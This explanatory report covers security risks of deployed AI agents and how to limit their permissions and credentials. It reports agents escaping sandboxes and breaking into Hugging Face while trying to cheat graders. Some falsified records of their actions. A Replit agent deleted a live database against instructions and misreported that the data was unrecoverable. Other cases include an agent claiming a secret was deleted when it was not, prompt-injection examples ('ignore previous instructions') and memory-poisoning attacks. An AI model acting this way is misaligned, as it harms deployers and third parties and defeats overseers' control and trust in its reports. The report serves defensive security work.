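# Securing deployed AI agents: policy recommendations and cooperation with the security policy community

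## What is a deployed AI agent, and what makes its access risky?

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and carries out actions through tools, with some independence from its user. It is deployed once an organisation or individual runs it for actual work. While a chatbot drafts an email for the user to send, an agent can send the email, change a file, run a program or make a payment. To do this it needs access to real accounts, so anyone who gains influence over the agent also gains influence over those accounts.

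Securing such agents is partly an ordinary computer security problem, and the field has decades of practice in limiting what users and programs may do. But nobody yet knows how to make a language model reliably ignore instructions from the wrong source.

### The parts of an agent and the parties behind it

The US government's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software", the ordinary code that gives the model its tools. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, issued the request and limited its questions to agents whose actions leave lasting changes outside the agent itself, which excludes most chatbots.

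A language model on its own only turns text into more text. When its output contains a request to use a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the resulting loop, in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes, updates the state, and repeats until it reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to go on. Some tools, such as file search, only fetch information, while others change something, such as a command that sends an email.

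Most agents also have a memory, a store of notes on earlier work that the scaffolding can feed back to the model. They hold credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a service that the holder may use it. They also have triggers, the term that *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) uses for the conditions on which an agent acts. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A trigger can be a person's request or the arrival of an email. An email trigger lets an outsider set the agent to work while nobody is watching.

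Office software has automated tasks for decades without a language model. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that programmers largely write a conventional program's workflow in advance, while an agent works out its steps and their order as it runs, based on the task and what it has read so far.

A deployed agent involves several parties. The model developer trains the language model. The agent developer builds the scaffolding around it and chooses the tools. A tool provider, often a separate company, supplies the connection to a mailbox or a payment service. The deployer runs the agent and grants it access. One firm can fill several of these roles. Usually the agent also affects a third party who never chose to deal with one, such as a supplier whose payment is misdirected or a customer whose records leak.

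Because of this division, no single party has all the knowledge that security depends on. A model developer can measure how often attacks on its model succeed but does not know which accounts a given deployer will connect. The deployer knows the accounts but usually cannot inspect the model. CAISI therefore asked in its request which documentation from model developers would help the companies that build agents on their models.

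### One task, step by step

Suppose a company runs an AI office assistant that can read email, edit shared files and pay invoices. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes studying a similar use case, in which an agent helps staff with everyday tasks and needs delegated access to several data sources. On Friday, an accounts clerk asks the assistant to pay the week's supplier invoices.

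| Step | Credential in use | Whose text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk makes the request | The clerk's own login | The clerk's |
| The assistant searches the inbox and opens the attached invoices | Mailbox token | That of anyone who knows the email address |
| It compares each invoice with the orders in a shared folder | File-storage token | That of everyone who can edit the folder, perhaps including outside partners |
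| It sends payment orders to the bank | Payment key | The bank's replies |
| It marks the invoices as paid and emails confirmations to the suppliers | File-storage and mailbox tokens | No new text, but company data goes out |
| It saves notes for next week | None outside the agent | Whatever the earlier steps brought in |

Untrusted text comes in through the inbox and the shared folder, at steps that look harmless because the agent is only reading. The agent makes the payment later, with a different credential, and by then the clerk's request and a stranger's invoice are part of the same text in the model's input. Dehghantanha advises operators to treat emails, web pages and uploaded documents as hostile. The model's output is also untrusted and needs checking before anything executes it.

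The company can then come to harm in three ways. An attacker can hijack the assistant, the assistant can make a mistake or exceed its instructions, or someone can steal a credential or take over one of the components.

### Hijacking by text

Attackers usually hijack an agent through prompt injection. They hide instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system adds hidden text to their CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

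Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. David C concludes that a complete fix for prompt injection may never exist.

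In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into saying what its developer forbids. He argues that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as a problem that mostly embarrasses the model's vendor, although it harms the user.

An attacker may not need to include an instruction. Kim and colleagues list "malicious data injection" as a separate method, in which the harmful content is a false value, such as a wrong figure in a payment. An invoice with a fraudster's account number contains no command for a filter to find. This kind of fraud existed long before AI, and whether it works on the office assistant depends on whether anything checks the account number against an independent record.

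### The confused deputy

In these cases, the attacker uses permissions that belong to the agent. Security engineers call a program misused this way a confused deputy, a term from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy worked at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a runnable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its home directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

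The compiler was allowed to write to that file, which the customer had no right to touch. Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer and its own licence, and no way to keep them separate. He proposed capabilities, references that identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The compiler would use one capability for its statistics and another, which the customer had to supply, for the debugging output.

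The office assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it can order a payment from the company's account when a stranger who emails an invoice cannot. Hardy's remedy only partly applies to agents. His compiler's programmers knew in advance what each write was for and could tie it to the right authority. In an agent, the purpose of each action depends on how the model reads mixed text, so a misled model can pick the correct capability for the wrong reason. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to drop the use case if the remaining risk is too high.

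### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for spotting agents that an attacker can use to steal data. Such an agent has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant an instruction that gets the agent to collect the data and send it out. The theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing.

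Access to a mailbox alone gives an agent all three, because a mailbox holds private messages, receives mail from anyone, and can send mail out. Willison imagines an email asking the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. The ability to send data out is the hardest of the three to recognise. An agent that cannot send email can still leak data if it can load an image from a web address, because the address can contain the stolen text.

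The rule covers data theft, but not everything the office assistant could do wrong. A false payment requires only that the assistant reads untrusted content and can make payments. Blocking its outgoing email would close one route for leaks but would not reduce the risk of payment fraud.

### Mistakes and thefts

An agent can do damage without an attacker. CAISI's request lists the risk that an uncompromised model behaves in a way that threatens security, alongside attacks through data and hidden backdoors in models. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. It disables security updates because they require a restart, which meets the stated goal but defeats its purpose. Similarly, the office assistant could pay disputed invoices along with the rest if the clerk asked it to "clear the outstanding invoices".

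An agent's errors matter more than a chatbot's because the agent acts on them. Attackers can also exploit these errors. Language models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and Kim and colleagues describe attackers who register the commonly invented names and publish malicious code under them. A coding agent that invents one of these names then installs the attacker's code.

An attacker who steals an agent's credential can bypass the model. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo explain that an ordinary access key or bearer token does not prove who is using it, so any person or program that obtains it can use it. Developers often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and an agent's many connections create more chances for a leak. A thief with the office assistant's payment key could use it without deceiving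 the assistant, so better resistance to prompt injection would not protect the company from this attack.

A compromised component works in much the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a fictional procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access rights, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's identity. For the office assistant, the minor tool might be a third-party program for reading scanned invoices, which nobody in the company thinks of as part of the payment system.

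### Why harm can outlast the session

Memory lets a malicious email keep doing harm after it has left the model's context. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example very close to the office assistant's case, in which an email falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but one with memory may save the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice.

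Yang and colleagues planted one malicious text in the first of a series of tasks, then had the agent continue with ordinary work. They tested five memory systems with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Depending on the memory system, the attacker's goal showed up in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of these series. When a second model had tuned the text to each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%. A well-filled memory gave some protection. In longer series of mixed tasks, where memory already held about fifty harmless conversations, one system showed no later effect. In the system with the highest rate, about 5% of later tasks went wrong, though 45% of the series had at least one such task.

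In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied false memories about the user that lie dormant until a later conversation touches on them. GPT-5.5 stored a false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 15 of 200 attempts aimed at agent actions. Once a later session had retrieved the false memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. When attacks that failed earlier are also counted, the paper reports success in up to 66% of agent tests on tasks close to the attacker's goal.

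Standing access, permission that stays valid between tasks until someone withdraws it, also prolongs harm. A stolen token works for as long as the service accepts it. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns of systems that check permissions only at start-up and keep relying on the result after circumstances have changed. If the office assistant keeps its payment key all week for a job it does on Fridays, an attacker can use the key on the other days too. Deleting the malicious email afterwards would not withdraw the key or clean the agent's memory. In all five systems that Yang and colleagues tested, the planted instruction also appeared in memory entries the agent wrote after the attack, so removing the original entry may not be enough.

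### Rules made for people and for fixed programs

Most company rules about who may do what assume that the user is either a person or a program that behaves predictably. Employees get access by role, often more than their jobs need, and the company relies on their judgement and accountability to prevent misuse. An agent with the same access can work through far more material, far faster. Fisher and Galluzzo add that it may try several routes to a goal and use data or tools that nobody expected it to use. Many people also give an agent their own password. If an agent pays an invoice using a clerk's password, the logs record the clerk as the payer, and the company can't tell from them who acted.

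Access rules for conventional software depend on knowing what the program will do. An administrator can list the files that a payroll program needs and block all others. Booth and colleagues raise the open question of how to set "least privilege", the minimum access for a task, when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable" at deployment. Agents are also harder to test, because the same request can lead to different actions on different days.

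NIST staff analysed the replies to CAISI's request and found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that the basic principles of computer security still apply, with adaptation (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*).

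## What has gone wrong when agents held real access?

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six AI agents that had their own email accounts, files and command line. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the results in eleven case studies. The researchers could impersonate others, apply pressure or just ask for things, much as strangers might with an agent on a public channel.

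### Six agents on shared servers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging apps. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and talked to people, and sometimes to other agents, on the chat service Discord. Each had an owner who had set it up and could withdraw its permissions, but the other researchers could message it too. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also edit any file in their workspace, including the files containing their instructions.

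One agent, Ash, disabled its own email client to protect a secret. A researcher who was not its owner had asked Ash to keep a fictional password confidential. After Ash let slip that a secret existed, though not what it was, the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and when the researcher kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, then approved again when Ash asked for confirmation. Ash wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

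The owner had to reinstall the email software by hand. Ash's permissions suited the job badly, since it could remove its entire email program but couldn't delete an individual message. Ash could also have suggested that the researcher change the password.

In another case, a researcher took over Ash by changing a display name on Discord, where users can change their display names but their user IDs are permanent. The researcher first adopted the owner's name in a channel where the researcher and Ash had already talked, and Ash compared the IDs and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. At the researcher's request, Ash deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and character, and accepted a new name and a new administrator. Ash had the powers of an owner's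 assistant, and nothing outside the model checked who was giving it orders.

The agent Jarvis managed a mailbox in which researchers had planted personal data. It refused when a researcher asked directly for the Social Security number contained in one email. When the researcher asked for the full email, Jarvis sent it with the number, a bank account and medical details unredacted. Jarvis had the same access to the mailbox both times, so the protection depended entirely on how the request was worded.

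The most elaborate attack used Ash's memory. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document online, and later added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to behave in particular ways. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until it complied. Ash removed people from the server and sent manipulative emails meant to make another agent shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. Because Ash had saved a link rather than a fixed note, the researcher could give it new instructions at any time.

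The other seven cases vary widely, and one of them is a success.

| Case | What happened | Access involved |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from strangers | Agents ran commands and handed over data for people who were not their owners. Ash gave one of them a list of 124 emails and the text of nine | Command line, mailbox |
| Loops | Two agents with instructions to answer each other kept going for about an hour. A request to monitor a file left two programs running with no stopping point | Scheduler, command line |
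| Overload | Agents kept a growing file on a researcher who asked them to remember every conversation. Ten emails with large attachments then put the mail server out of action | Mailbox, storage |
| Blocked topics | The model provider's service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects with an "unknown error" | The provider's control of the model |
| Guilt | A researcher whose name Ash had published demanded one concession after another, until Ash agreed to leave the server. The owner reversed this with one message | Memory files, chat |
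| Shared skills | One agent taught another to download research papers | Command line, web |
| Defamation | A researcher posing as the owner got Ash to email a false accusation to its contacts | Mailbox |

Shapira and colleagues also describe five attempts that did not go as the attackers planned. An agent decoded a disguised instruction to spread a malicious message and refused. Jarvis would not alter stored emails directly, although it had access to the files. Two agents rejected an email from a researcher posing as their owner, but their check was weak because they asked for confirmation from the owner's Discord account, which the email had said was stolen.

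The set-up limits how far these results apply to other deployments. Shapira and colleagues state that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which the agents are not meant for several users and untrusted people should have no direct access to channels such as Discord. An owner who followed this advice would have avoided the display-name attack as the researchers carried it out. Attackers could still have reached the agent by email, because anyone can write to a mailbox.

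The study also did not try to estimate failure rates. It argues that a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, while proving that a system is robust takes far more evidence. The researchers did not record every failed attempt. Several of them had tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one found the gap between channels.

### Penetration tests of two commercial products

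Commercial products go through code reviews and release checks that a laboratory's home-made set-up lacks. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (May 2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research examined whether these checks make the products safer. In 2025 they ran penetration tests on two proprietary agent products, trying to break in so that the owners could repair the weaknesses.

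The first product helped programmers fix bugs on GitHub, a site where they store code and report problems with it. When a developer put a special tag on a bug report, the assistant read the report, searched the code and proposed a fix. Outsiders could file reports, so the assistant could end up reading a stranger's text. The testers hid instructions that did not appear on the web page but were in the raw text the assistant read. A developer could therefore tag a report without seeing the instructions in it.

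The assistant could run approved commands on a command line. Some of those commands can start other programs, which let the testers run their own code on the machine that hosted the assistant. From there they could connect to the outside world and reach cloud storage that held copies of code from the projects using the service. The assistant needed to read one project and suggest a change, but its permissions let someone who could only report a bug reach code from unrelated projects.

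The second product was a platform where customers built their own chatbots and added tools written in Python. The platform ran this code in a container meant to isolate it from the rest of the system. The container had unrestricted outgoing network access and held security certificates and details of internal services. Its storage also kept data between sessions, so one customer might have found files left by another. When the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control, it flagged the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging feature let customers run tools without going through the model, so they could have run such code even if the model had refused every request for it.

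Eykholt and colleagues reported the flaws to the owners and then asked the development teams what protections they had relied on. The GitHub assistant's developers replied that anyone who tagged a bug report was consenting to whatever the agent did next. They had also assumed that the company's existing monitoring would catch suspicious behaviour, but it did not, because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an unknown address. The paper does not report whether the owners fixed the flaws.

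To see whether agent security had improved since the tests, the same team reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. It had gained several protections, including lists of approved users, sandboxes for tools and automatic checks of its settings. But its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default, with all the permissions of the person who installed it. In theory, a hidden instruction could lead the agent to switch off its defences. The settings had also become so complicated that users could easily weaken the protections by mistake.

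### Hijacking and stolen credentials

EchoLeak was a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Paktiti's *Securing agentic apps* describes how hidden instructions in an email or document could make Copilot search a company's internal files and send the results to an attacker. The user did not have to click on anything. The attack was possible because Copilot had permission to read those files and a way to send data out. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw and revealed it in June 2025. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected.

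In May 2026 an intruder got into internal systems at Composio, which connects agents to other companies' software. Composio (2026) responded by deleting every API key (a credential that programs use to access its service) created before the evening of 22 May. Mintlify, whose Slack agent used Composio to connect to other services, warned that the intruder may have accessed its users' credentials for those services. Mintlify disabled the affected features, revoked the credentials it held with Composio, and found no sign that its own systems had been compromised.

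Mintlify learned of the problem from a notice about its supplier. The weak point was a supplier's component, like the invoice-reading program in the office assistant example.

### Mistakes in ordinary use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin discovered the loss and described it publicly. The agent had said that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

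No attacker was involved. The agent could write to the live database while it was still developing the application, and the only barrier was an instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* made smaller mistakes of this kind before anyone attacked them. When a researcher told one to check its email and respond when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly because the instruction didn't specify when to stop. Shapira and colleagues spent several days refining the wording and ended up limiting the agent to unread emails. A repeated reply does little damage, but an agent with a payment key could make the same mistake and pay an invoice twice.

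### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. The agents ran in sandboxes, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally and that could reach the internet. Many of them used the same Artifactory credential.

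According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble started two months earlier, in May, when agents in training used the shared credential to leave each other notes in Artifactory. Some of them exploited a flaw in Artifactory to get online. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator credentials for it. On 8 July, after OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, agents found a new way to post messages there and regained internet access.

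METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Two staff from METR, an independent evaluator, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days working at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents later took part in the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They could already work out the hidden string, but they assumed in their reasoning that the grading software would also check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do. They went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader.

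On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, all with upload permission, and posted them for the other agents. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials when processing it. Other agents then exploited further flaws to run commands on those servers. Within 13 hours of first running code in one server process, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

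Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through monitoring that uses a language model to sort security alerts. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it or who was running it.

OpenAI had seen several warning signs by then. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and noticed the agents' improvised messaging, but the team on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over Artifactory. They removed the shared credential from new work, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board in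 late May, but that those leading the July response did not understand its significance.

OpenAI connected the two cases only on 20 July, while investigating an alert from the day before. It found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two after the break-in. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In one run, agents based on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to create a new administrator credential.

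The trade publication CX Today reports that Anthropic, too, has disclosed three incidents in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests.

### The WorkOS data leak

Individuals, as well as large AI companies, can cause such incidents. In October 2026, an agent run by a single security researcher took customer records from WorkOS, which sells login systems to software companies. WorkOS reported in its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that the agent had escaped its testing environment.

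The researcher was running cybersecurity benchmarks with ARTEX, a framework for AI penetration testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), which summarises the bulletin, the agent got into an internal sales tool that anyone on the internet could reach. The tool accepted a predictable credential that developers had meant only for their own computers. Because nothing limited the number of requests, the agent could then copy records in bulk, including business contacts, summaries of sales calls and support conversations.

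The agent first accessed the tool on 25 October. WorkOS found out on 30 October, when an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. The bulk copying was over by then. WorkOS learned that an escaped agent was responsible only because the researcher read the company's public notice and came forward. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched the researcher's records against the company's logs, which confirms where the requests came from. The researcher says the agent acted by accident, and neither side has explained how it got out of its sandbox.

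### What the evidence says about frequency

This evidence can't show how often agents in everyday use cause harm, because none of it gives both the number of failures and the number of agents or tasks that could have failed. Eykholt and colleagues found serious flaws in both products their paper covers, but their team tests systems regularly and the paper does not explain why these two were chosen. They may have been the most instructive. The laboratory experiments on poisoned memory give percentages, but only for cases where someone has already attacked. The real-world rate also depends on how many attackers try and how much access deployers grant.

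Even for the Hugging Face break-in, where investigators had thousands of pages of records, the share of agents that took part depends on which agents are counted. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these experiments joined the attack. But METR found that more than 90% took part among the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. An agent's chance of joining thus depended heavily on whether it had found the other agents.

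The conditions were also unusual. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. That is a reason not to apply the test results directly to ordinary users. However, OpenAI was measuring its own product, and a company that builds its own agent around the same model may not have equivalent protections. METR did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

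Published incidents probably leave out many failures. Ash reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox, and an owner who trusted the report would have recorded a success. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts it examined had falsified part of the record of their actions, mostly in small tests. Monitoring also has gaps. Bot Mutiny reports an estimate by outside testers that on the order of 10% of the eligible internal traffic of OpenAI's coding agent went unmonitored between May and July 2026. OpenAI had put the gap at under 0.1% in March.

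Incident databases can also make the problem look bigger than it is. *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes about 500,000 users of Anthropic's Claude Cowork as "exposed" because the agent could escape its sandbox and read files such as cloud credentials. But the entry is about a vulnerability that researchers at Accomplish AI discovered, and the 500,000 are users it could have affected. Counting this entry alongside the WorkOS leak would mix possible harm with actual harm.

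Incident reports are more useful for finding causes. WorkOS traced the leak to an exposed tool, a weak credential, missing request limits and slow detection, and concluded that proper controls at those points would have reduced the damage or prevented it. A deployer can check its own systems for the same gaps without knowing how common such incidents are.

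## How can an agent's permissions and credentials be limited?

In several of these incidents, the agent had access that its task didn't require. Replit's agent could write to a live database while it was still building the application, and the GitHub assistant that IBM tested could reach code from unrelated projects. Deployers can limit such access by granting only what each task needs, issuing credentials that soon expire, giving the agent its own identity, and running it in a sandbox. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they still apply when an attacker misleads the model. Preventing attackers from misleading the model requires separate defences against prompt injection.

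### Least privilege for each task

To apply least privilege to the office assistant, the deployer grants it a permission for each step of the Friday payment run and blocks everything else. Each permission covers one kind of operation on one service, such as reading the mailbox or creating a payment. The deployer can also set conditions on payments, such as a maximum amount and a list of approved supplier accounts. The service, or a gateway in front of it, checks every request against these rules. The permissions expire when the run ends.

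The assistant then can't delete mail or open the payroll folder, whatever instructions an email contains. The list of approved accounts would also stop a payment to a fraudster, as long as the assistant can't edit the list.

A deployer can also split the work between agents that each have their own tools and data. One agent could read the mailbox and extract amounts and account numbers, while another holds the payment key and has no access to the emails. Instructions hidden in an invoice would then not reach the paying agent directly, although a false account number still could. Kim and colleagues point out that this makes agents less useful, and that dividing an agent into effective parts with minimal privileges is an unsolved problem.

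### Short-lived credentials from a vault

A vault is a separate service that stores secrets and can issue temporary credentials. When the payment run starts, the assistant's scaffolding sends the vault proof of which program it is and where it is running. The vault checks the deployer's rules and issues a token that works for only one service and expires at a set time. The scaffolding attaches this token to a request after the model has chosen the action, so the token never enters the model's text. After the token expires, the service rejects it and the scaffolding must request another from the vault.

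*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft for internet standards by engineers from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. It requires keeping credentials away from the model, because prompt injection could get the model to disclose them. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern", partly because they usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

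A community group at the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards for the internet, recommends in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes. Storing a token in a vault does not shorten its lifetime, and the group describes deployments that kept tokens with four-month lifetimes in vaults for agents to use. The group also noted in March 2026 that most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required API keys for direct access to their models. A deployer who wanted to keep static keys away from agents therefore needed a gateway for the model itself.

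A simple calculation illustrates how much scope and lifetime matter. Multiply the number of services a token opens by the hours it remains valid. With figures invented for illustration, suppose the office assistant has a token for 12 services that lasts 90 days:

12 services × 90 days × 24 hours = 25,920 service-hours

A 15-minute token for two services exposes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 service-hours. Even if the assistant gets a new token on each of 13 Fridays, the total is only 6.5 service-hours.

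This measure doesn't account for what the token allows or how fast an agent can act. An hour of access to the bank counts the same as an hour of access to the staff calendar. An agent can make thousands of requests in an hour, so 15 minutes may be enough for serious damage. Most importantly, the measure covers only the risk from a stolen token. An attacker who hijacks the assistant doesn't need to steal one, because the scaffolding will fetch a fresh token for any permitted payment the model requests.

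Automatic renewal can also bring back standing access. If the scaffolding renews a 15-minute token all week, the assistant can pay invoices on any day. The OpenID Foundation therefore recommends "zero standing privilege", under which each renewal requires a new decision about whether the agent should have access.

### The case against shared passwords

The OpenID Foundation group argues that the most pressing threat to agent systems is people sharing their credentials with agents. Its members report that AI assistants at some private equity firms use partners' logins to reach email and documents during acquisitions, and that some insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. No one can then tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. Software that detects hijacked accounts also works less well, because it relies on each login having one user with steady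 habits.

The group gives no count of such cases, and its foundation develops some of the standards the group recommends as a remedy. Other figures suggest that weak credentials are common. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis by the company Astrix Security of 5,205 open-source tool servers, which connect agents to files and services. The analysis found that 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password. The analysis covers the login methods the servers use, but not how many people hand over their own credentials.

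Whether credential sharing is the most pressing threat depends on the kind of harm. Giving an agent its own identity helps investigators determine who acted, and lets a company revoke the office assistant's access without locking out the clerk. It would not have stopped Replit's agent from deleting a database, because the problem there was what the agent was able to do, and everyone already knew who had acted.

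### One OAuth request from user to service

An agent with its own identity still needs a way to show that it is acting for someone. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two options. Under impersonation, the agent receives a token that identifies only the person it is acting for, so the service receiving the token can't tell the two apart. Under delegation, the token identifies both the person and the agent.

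For the office assistant, delegation could work as follows:

1. The clerk logs in through the company's authorization server, which issues a token representing the clerk. This token can state that the assistant may act for the clerk.
2. The assistant's scaffolding sends the server the clerk's token and the assistant's own, and requests permission to create payments. It also has to prove its identity, because otherwise a thief could trade a stolen token for new ones.
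3. The server validates both tokens, applies the company's rules and issues a new token for the payment service.
4. The scaffolding sends the new token with the payment order. The payment service checks the token, carries out the order and logs both names.

The new token would contain these statements:

| Field | Value in this example | What it tells the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorization server | Who vouches for the token |
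| Subject | The clerk | On whose behalf the request comes |
| Actor | The office assistant | Who is making the request |
| Audience | The payment service | Where the token is valid |
| Scope | Create payments | What the holder may do |
| Expiry | Friday, 10:15 | When to stop accepting it |

None of these fields shows whether the clerk wanted this particular payment. The assistant's token is still genuine even if a malicious invoice has misled the assistant. An OAuth extension allows finer permissions that could name a payee or an amount, but someone has to supply the right values.

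Revoking the original token does not automatically revoke the new one, because the exchange does not link them. If the company cancels the clerk's login token at 10:05, the payment token can remain valid until 10:15 unless the company's systems pass on the cancellation. The payment service can close this gap by checking the token with the authorization server each time, which takes an extra request. The OpenID Foundation recommends such live checks or revocation lists, together with a way to cancel an agent's identity without affecting the person's account.

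Longer delegation chains cause more problems. If the assistant passes the payment to a second agent, the token can list both, but the standard tells services to ignore earlier agents when deciding on access. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds that no common rules exist for validating the path through several exchanges. Both documents are drafts that propose such rules.

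An agent may also serve several people at once. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an agent acting for a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions. OAuth is designed for one person granting access, so it doesn't specify whether the agent gets only the permissions all twelve share or every permission any of them has.

### Rival designs for agent identity

According to Kim and colleagues, identity designs differ in whether an identity belongs to the user, the agent or a single task. A task identity limits access most tightly, but the company has to issue and track many more identities. The designs also differ in who vouches for the agent and what evidence a service receives.

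| Design | How a service recognises the agent | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) | The agent has a unique identifier and short-lived credentials, like other software in a data centre | Does not require secure hardware or a person's signature |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG) | The company's login provider vouches for access to each application | Gives no evidence about the agent's key or the machine it runs on |
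| AAuth | The agent signs every request with its own key | Proof of the platform is optional |
| Decentralised identifiers | The parties verify identities without a central registry | Harder to build and coordinate |
| OpenID Federation | Organisations that both sides trust sign statements about agents and tools | Does not itself enforce permissions or stop prompt injection |

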